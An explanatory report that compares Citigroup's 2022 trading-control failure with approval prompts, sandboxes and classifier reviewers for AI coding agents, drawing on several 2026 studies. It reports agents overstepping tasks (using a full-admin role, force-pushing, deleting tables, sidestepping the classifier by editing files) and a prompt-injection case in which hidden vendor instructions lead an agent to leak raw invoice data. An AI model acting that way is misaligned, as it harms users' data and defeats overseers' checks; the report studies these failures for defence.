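At 09:07 the trader opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, and discovered the error. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed an $800 million bet on falling shares, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader returned to PTE and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. The risk system gave the trader new evidence because it showed the bank's current holdings, unlike the faulty field in PTE.

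### The block that New York had

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The bank had never extended this block to the European version of PTE, which had only the soft block that the trader dismissed. Both regulators called the missing hard block the primary control against errors in basket size, and the FCA concluded that it would have cancelled the entire order.

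A hard block could have stopped the basket despite the missing data that affected the soft block. It could have fired without a total, as the soft block did, or added up the individual orders, as the confirmation screen did correctly moments later.

PTE had another hard block, which stopped any order for more than 95% of the average number of a company's shares traded in a day. It applied to orders that went straight to an exchange or an outside broker, but not to those that passed through CitiSmart's algorithms, as this one did. According to the FCA, this block too would have stopped every order in the basket.

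Gaps like this are hard to find by testing one program at a time. An outside reviewer appointed at the PRA's request found that Citigroup had tested its algorithms within each system but had not followed trades from one system to the next. An end-to-end test could have entered an absurd basket into PTE, overridden the soft blocks and recorded how much of the basket passed through all the systems.

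### Setting the limits

A hard block can cover the right kind of order but have too high a threshold to catch an error. The average share order in the basket the trader intended would have been worth about $166,000. The typing error raised the average to roughly $1.3 billion, which was below the hard limit of $2 billion per share order. Three days later, Citigroup reduced that limit to $250 million.

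The lower limit would have stopped far more, but it could not have replaced a limit on the total value of the orders. If each of the 291 orders that got through had been worth just under $250 million, they would have totaled about $73 billion.

On 13 May Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a European basket. The limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, but it would catch nearly every repetition of the same mistake. Typing a dollar value into the units field multiplies the order by about 7,700, so any intended sale above roughly $520,000 would exceed the limit. But a trader who typed an extra zero in the correct field would create a $580 million basket, which the hard block would let through. The safeguard on its total value would again be a soft block.

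A lower limit would catch more of these ordinary errors but also stop more large baskets that clients wanted. The limit based on daily trading volume avoids part of this problem because it adjusts to each share. A $50 million order may be routine for a very large company and amount to several days' trading for a small one. Neither notice reports how often the New York block stopped legitimate orders.

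Thresholds can also become outdated. One of CitiSmart's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, which was a reasonable way to avoid false blocks while the pandemic made markets volatile, but did not review it until after the mistaken order. In May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA judged that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

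### Monitoring teams that missed the order

Citigroup also had people watching for bad orders. The team responsible for monitoring the trading desk's orders was on scheduled leave that morning, and a team that normally monitored clients' orders took over at 08:48. Eight minutes later, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts in six seconds, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The covering team could have seen on the monitoring screen that all the orders came from one trader, but it did not escalate the alerts. Its members were calling trading desks and searching the news to find out why the market was falling.

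A second team watched for disorderly trading through separate software, which filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts and so hid most of the value at risk. The regulators don't give a reason for the filter, but it may have been a response to too many alerts. The team emailed the first alert at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

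CitiSmart kept the 242 orders suspended without relying on either team. The alerts about them went unanswered, but the orders would have resumed only if somebody had released them. The 284 alerts about large orders did not stop any of those orders.

### Keeping a hard block working

Enforced constraints need people to maintain them, and this had gone wrong at Citigroup before. A system that quotes prices to clients enforced a maximum trade size on each quote, but traders could change the maximum. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes, including 31 increases. The bank's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the system did not enforce that policy and the traders did not know about it.

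In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks in one system because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled a check for duplicate orders, and nobody noticed. Four months later, the system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in all. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup did, because Citigroup's monitors were waiting for alerts from a check that was no longer running. A hard block that rarely triggers looks the same whether it is working or broken, whereas people may notice when a warning they used to see stops appearing.

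Zawya reported that Citigroup's German business attributed the May 2022 order to "an individual error". The regulators accepted that a trader's mistake had started the incident but punished the bank for its controls. British regulators fined it £61.6 million. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, fined it €12.975 million for ineffective trading limits and a failure to prevent erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

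After the May 2022 crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, began a review of such controls across the EU (ESMA, 2024). Most firms had them, but ESMA found their implementation and governance often divergent and "not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). It then issued guidance to national supervisors (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. This ranking, like the one in safety engineering, is based on judgement rather than measurement.

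In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Some firms, however, had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls.

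## Approval prompts and automatic blocking in coding agents

Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 soft blocks with one click, whereas a developer using a coding agent answers approval requests one at a time. There can be hundreds of these requests in a day, though, and nearly all concern harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and a classifier blocked 89%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment's design may have affected the size of the gap. The experiment also didn't measure how often either safeguard stops legitimate commands.

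### What can happen before a command runs

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, lines of text that tell the operating system to run a test, move a file or delete a folder. Claude Code's Manual mode pauses before most commands and shows the developer an approval prompt. The developer can allow the command once, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for commands of that kind.

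Approval prompts usually give the developer little to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Better screens may help, but a short command can run code that it doesn't show. For example, "make migrate" runs whatever the project's files define under that name, so a developer who hasn't opened those files doesn't know what it will do.

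A sandbox is a permission constraint that makes some actions impossible. Claude Code's sandbox specifies which folders and network addresses the agent can reach, and the agent needs fewer approvals inside those limits (InfoQ, 2025). If the agent confuses two folders, it can't delete the one outside the sandbox. It can still damage the project, because its job requires permission to change those files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox restricts only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run without it. Sandboxes also need upkeep, since somebody has to configure each new capability.

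In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The program first applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules, then lets through most reads and most edits to files in the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The classifier compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. In one case inside Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

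Developers can also turn off the checks by using a mode that Anthropic calls bypassPermissions. Commands then run immediately unless they match a deny rule or one of a few built-in exceptions.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the experiment. It has since extended the default to terminal sessions on every plan.

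### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

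The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show that command. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline would reflect their haste rather than fatigue.

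Fatigue can't account for most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have developed a habit of approving commands in earlier work with agents, or they may not have understood what the command did. Automation bias is another possible explanation, since the agent had presumably proposed sensible commands until then. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On these figures, showing fewer prompts would at best raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%.

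The decline in refusals is still large enough for extra prompts to do harm. Suppose one program asks about every command, and the developer has a 5% chance of refusing a dangerous one that comes after 50 others. A second program asks about only a few commands, including 70% of the dangerous ones. If the developer refuses 17% of those, the second program stops about 12% of all dangerous commands, more than twice as many as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though it did not test real reviewers.

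### How much the human check added

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. This means that both safeguards caught 137 commands (937 − 800) and neither caught 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
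| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The human check alone stopped 13.6% and the classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder than average for people to recognise as dangerous. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two might account for most of the 116, and the overlap between what people and the classifier missed might be quite different with another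 set.

The calculation also assumes that people would review commands the same way with a classifier in place, which the experiment did not test. Developers might read commands more carefully if they saw only the few that the classifier flagged, or less carefully if they knew the classifier had already approved them.

### Problems with the experiment

Anthropic evaluated its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which is some protection. But the announcement doesn't include the commands or the instructions that testers received, so nobody else can check how obvious the danger was.

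The testers were also working in a test environment, where a command that deleted a database would not have destroyed their own data or their colleagues' work. Most developers would presumably look harder at such a command on their own systems. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a developer would do on a live system, but the ranking would change only if the real figure were much higher. Even if real developers refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only about 41%.

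A more serious omission is the false-block rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment and been useless. Anthropic measured false blocks separately in March, but there is no similar figure for people. People refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary use, but some of those refusals are presumably right, and others may only mean that the developer wanted to do the task differently.

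The dangerous commands were probably easier to recognise than most real accidents. They replaced whatever the agent had proposed, so they may have had little to do with the tester's task. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request should be good at catching such unrelated commands. When an agent goes wrong by itself, the harmful command is often a plausible step towards what the user wanted.

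### How developers avoid the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. The planted commands are better evidence of carelessness because the right answer was known.

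Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. It isn't surprising that they read plans, since a plan describes the direction of the work and comes up less often than a command, and many users have chosen a mode in which the agent must plan first. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so the 39% shows that users disagree with plans and doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous step in one.

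Many developers set up their agents to skip some approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests, removes little protection. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" removes nearly all of it, because Python is a general programming language and a one-line program can delete any file that the user can delete. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly every user who had written a rule had largely given up the check. If they are shares of those who had written rules, about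 half had.

The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command that began with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of the agent without any checks. Like the copied barcodes that nurses scanned, such rules leave the safeguard on but give it little to check. Some users turn approval off, which contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

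These workarounds reduce the share of dangerous commands that approval prompts stop, because a person can't refuse a command that never produces a prompt. If allow-rules covered half of all dangerous commands and people refused 13.6% of the rest, the prompts would stop about 7% overall.

Anthropic's auto mode enforces a constraint on the rules themselves. It keeps narrow rules but suspends broad ones, including those for Python, until the user leaves the mode. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* instead advises users to write narrow rules and warns that broad ones often erase the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard. This is a reminder to users who have already shown that they want fewer interruptions.

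### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for severity of harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. At 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

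These developers had mostly chosen their own mode, unlike the clinicians in the Philadelphia trials, who were randomly assigned a safeguard, and their choice may depend on how dangerous the work is. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, for *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers. Kunsman switches out of auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many developers do this, the manual group would include more sessions where a production-level accident is possible, and it could show more serious harm even if manual approval worked just as well as auto mode.

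The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions in every 100,000 would contain serious unrequested harm, making manual approval slightly safer. With the true flagging rates, auto mode could just as well be safer.

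Auto mode sessions may also be longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm in each one and make auto mode look worse than it is. Some manual sessions probably ran under broad allow-rules, so the developer may never have seen the command that did the damage. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about the two modes as people used them, but weak evidence about what would happen if a given developer switched modes.

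### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports the 0.4% false-block rate and the 17% miss rate. The false-block rate is based on 10,000 actions that the agent took for Anthropic's employees. The miss rate is based on only 52 harmful actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. The classifier missed about nine of them, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

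The classifier works in two stages, which show the trade-off between missed harmful actions and false blocks. On its own, the first stage, a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, would stop 8.5% of legitimate actions and miss 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which reduces false blocks to 0.4% but also releases some harmful actions, raising misses to 17%. For the online shop with 50 harmful and 9,950 legitimate actions a month, the second stage would prevent about 806 false blocks and let through about five more harmful actions. The filter alone would be the better choice if a harmful action did the shop more than about 155 times as much harm as a false block. Deleting a customer database would probably do that much harm, unlike most mistaken refunds.

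In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then runs a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it, yet the classifier accepted requests like this as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

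Even a low false-block rate adds up over a session. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the agent never attempted anything harmful, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how many blocks were correct. False blocks in auto mode aren't much of a burden, because the agent usually only has to retry once.

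The error rates also get much worse when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode in April 2026 with 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk of the action unspecified. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, more than a third were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. With the unchecked edits included, 81.0% of harmful actions went through. When the agent couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, it often edited the relevant file directly, which unintentionally bypassed the check.

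The researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, and they say the result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Anthropic leaves project edits unchecked because developers can review them in version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. This in effect provides an undo period, which works for source code but doesn't help if the file describes a live system and another program acts on the change before anyone reviews it.

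Some commands can't be judged from their text alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project tool that does its job but also damages another file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the harmless twins, so its blocking didn't distinguish between them. In one example, a user asked for a database migration with "make migrate". Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables.

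Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in an isolated copy of the workspace. Their system, Caper, records which files changed, and a classifier uses that record to decide whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. In the migration example, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. Across the tasks, Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of their harmless counterparts.

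The same study compares a reminder with an enforced constraint under similar conditions. YoloFS, a rival design to Caper, also records what each command changed, but it shows the record to the agent and relies on the agent to undo any damage. In the same coding program and with the same agent, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage with YoloFS, compared with 6.9% with Caper. In 36 of the 102 YoloFS runs, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those runs ended in damage. Both designs had similar information, so much of the difference probably came from Caper's separate judge, which could stop the change.

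Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, and they ran auto mode with another company's models instead of Anthropic's, so its failure rate there may not match the real product's. Auto mode did better on a broader set of tasks from other researchers, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with it and 19.7% without any approval, although about two-fifths of those tasks involve deliberately planted instructions rather than accidents. Caper can restore files on the developer's machine, but it can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run.

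Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released its own replacement for approval prompts, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews only requests to do something the sandbox forbids. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. Under manual approval, the developer would have had to answer prompts for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

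This division relies mainly on the sandbox. The classifier reviews only 7% of actions, so its mistakes can affect only those, and OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox if it sends too many routine actions for review. But the classifier doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, where the agent can still ruin the project's files.

The companies also disagree about what a classifier should read. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, so it can check where the agent got a job number or a file name. Anthropic removes both to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic tried including them, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of harmful actions. Without them, however, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

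Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task. They did not compare the reviewer with people. To measure false blocks, they used requests that users had already approved, and the reviewer denied 0.9% of them. Since users approve nearly everything, some of those denials may have been correct.

| Test | Harmful actions caught | Legitimate actions blocked |
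|---|---|---|
| Planted commands (Anthropic, August 2026) | 89% | Not measured |
| Real harmful actions (Anthropic, March 2026) | 83% | 0.4% |
| Vague requests, checked actions only (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Synthetic cases, OpenAI's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

Catch rates are highest on cases a company wrote for its own test and lowest on an outside test designed to be hard. The catch rate a developer gets probably depends more on how precisely they word their requests than on which company's classifier they use, though none of these studies tested that directly.

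### The remaining 11%

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that a classifier is better than asking people to approve commands all day, but objected that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If each dangerous command independently has an 11% chance of passing, at least one of six will pass about half the time. A developer who runs agents overnight for months could easily reach six. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm. He worries more about malicious instructions than about accidents, but limiting access works against both.

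Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if a developer who has chosen to watch one risky operation reads more carefully than a tester on a fiftieth routine prompt, which is plausible. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. But the experiment didn't include such reviewers, so it didn't measure how much better they would do.

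The engineers Vorwerck interviewed add their own limits to auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but reads each code review Claude writes for a colleague before it goes out. At Garner Health, a platform manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Both limits concern irreversible external changes. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

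A deny rule is more reliable than the same instruction given in conversation. If a user types "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the classifier will block attempts to push. But the program doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so the classifier has to find it in the transcript at every check. In a long session, the program may shorten the transcript and remove the message, so Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

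## Redesigned approval requests and rules written by users

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Bad design may explain much of this failure, because shell commands are hard to read and the testers faced repeated prompts. If so, people should do better with fewer prompts, clearer prompts, or rules they write in advance to make most prompts unnecessary. Three experiments tested versions of these ideas. All simulated the agent's work, so nobody lost money or data by approving the wrong action.

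Rules written by users are attractive because the usual alternatives are poor. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, and found that commercial agents tend to offer either constant permission requests or an AI check that users can't always control.

### Most users asked to be asked

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

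One group approved or denied every action. In another, an Anthropic model had screened each action beforehand. Eight ran automatically and ten were sent to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The group that set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A "never" rule blocks the assistant outright, while an "ask" rule produces an approval prompt.

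| | Approved every action | Model chose when to ask | Wrote rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that went through | 40% (96 of 238) | 46% (142 of 308) | 60% (148 of 245) |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Users' own rules protected them less well than case-by-case approval did. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions stopped was 20 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group where the model chose when to ask, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Users refused few required actions, 5.9% in the group asked to approve every action and 3.1% where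 the model chose when to ask. In the rules group, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 required actions (2.9%), not counting any that users refused at prompts.

The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. As a result, they received prompts for 199 of the 245 unrequested actions and approved 133 of those (67%). Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

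People who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, so the people who saw them may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't explain the whole gap, because the 60% in the table already counts actions blocked by a "never" rule as stopped. Participants may have assumed that their rules had dealt with anything serious, but the experiment doesn't test that. Some approvals also contradicted what people had said beforehand. In 56 cases, a participant had said that an assistant should never take a certain kind of action, then chose an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved 24 of those actions when the prompt appeared.

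The experiment also gives little support to the idea that people would refuse more often if they saw fewer prompts. Two groups saw seven or eight fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, and neither stopped more unrequested actions. But the test, with 18 prompts in 11 minutes, was too short to measure fatigue, since refusals in Anthropic's experiment were lowest after 50 or more prompts.

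Approving an action wasn't always a mistake. A traveller may be glad of $12 travel insurance, and nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, users cared whether an action was allowed, whether it matched their wishes, and whether they could undo it. The groups still differed on an action that is harder to excuse, permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Among people who saw the prompt, 35% of the group asked to approve every action allowed the deletion, compared with 59% of the rules group.

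The comparison was not fully randomised, because Yan recruited some participants late and assigned them all to the rules group. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the gap between writing rules and approving everything was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

Because the categories were broad, "ask" was sometimes a sensible choice. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never" for that category, the rules would have stopped another 36 actions and cut the share that went through from 60% to 46%. The participants couldn't have known this, because they set the rules before seeing the day's actions. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, so their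 satisfaction would have been a poor guide to how well the rules protected them.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even a carefully chosen rule can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

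The user has permitted the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The violation depends on where the attachment came from and what the user said at the start, and the request shows neither. An approval prompt that shows only the next action therefore gives even an attentive reader no reason to refuse. A "never send" rule would stop the leak, but it would also block the summary that the auditor is supposed to get.

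The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The plainest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. It quoted the user's restriction, highlighted the relevant events and stated their combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and approving the request would send it to the auditor. Volunteers still had to judge for themselves whether that broke the restriction.

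| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from fuller screens that gave people facts they lacked, as the red outline around duplicate hospital orders did. The benefit of rearranging those facts is much less certain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The screen might have been expected to help most with violations that depended on several linked steps, but people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version.

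Better screens also have drawbacks. Suppose the online shop with 10,000 refunds and emails a month, 50 of them harmful, replaced the plainest screen with the consequence screen. At the experiment's rates, its employee would stop about 15 more harmful actions a month, but would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones and spend roughly 47 more hours reading. That trade-off would be absurd for small refunds but might be reasonable for a few dozen emails with confidential attachments. In practice, the employee would probably refuse fewer actions of both kinds. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious, while only one in 200 of the shop's requests would be.

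The groups were small, the volunteers were unpaid, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and the paper doesn't explain how they assigned people to screens. Harmful approvals still fell steadily from one screen to the next, which is fairly good evidence that information helps. But even with the best screen, people approved about one harmful request in four.

The program that traces where each file came from can also block requests. Hossain and colleagues tested it separately, without people, on 120 harmful and 120 legitimate requests. If it blocked every request that it classified as a violation or had too little evidence to classify, it would stop 113 of the harmful requests (94%) and 7 of the legitimate ones (6%). People using the best screen refused 76% of harmful requests and 14% of legitimate ones. The program did better on both measures, but the comparison is rough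 because the two tests used different cases.

In runs with two small language models, the gate reduced harmful attacks that took effect from 110 of 240 to 13, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 of 240 to 206. These results depend on a complete record of the agent's actions. When some events were missing, the gate detected only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, and agents finished 77% of legitimate tasks. The gate also needs the user's instructions in a form it can test. Without such instructions, it detected 38% of those violations and raised more false alarms.

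The consequence screen's statement comes from the same record as the gate's decision, so both would tend to miss the same connections. The volunteers saw only correct statements. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could produce the automation bias that the screen is meant to prevent, and they propose testing whether reviewers would notice the error. They also suggest sending people only the requests that the gate lacks the evidence to decide, and pointing out what evidence is missing. This would use human attention where the gate is weakest, but they haven't tested it.

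### How often to interrupt

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, try to time users' checks of an agent's work so that they save time. They based their model on how eight people dealt with agents' errors in a preliminary study. Users typically checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo everything from there. Checking more often takes extra time when nothing has gone wrong, but leaves less to search and redo when something has.

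Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and the user will check the result at the end. Let c be the time a check takes, d the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, and r the time the agent needs to redo a step. Under the model's assumptions, an extra check after step k saves time on average when

(1 − pᵏ) · (N − k) · r + (pᵏ − pᴺ) · k · d > pᵏ · c

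The first term is the rework the user avoids by catching an early error before the agent builds on it. The second is the searching the user avoids when the error comes later, because they already know the first k steps are correct. The right side is the effort of the extra check, which adds to the total only if the first k steps were correct. Otherwise, it replaces the check that would have found the error.

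In the researchers' simulated image-editing task, N is 16, c is 10 seconds, d is 3 and r is 10. If the agent gets 91% of steps right, a check after step 8 saves about 48 seconds on average and adds about 5. At 99%, it saves about 8 seconds and adds about 9, so the user should wait until the end to check. Waiting is also best at 99% under the full model, which covers every possible set of checks. When the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer, checking after nearly every step is best under that model.

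In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with checks at the points the model recommended and with a single check at the end. The recommended checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred them. With these checks, early errors took about 29% less time to deal with, errors in the middle about 2% less, and late errors 4.5% more.

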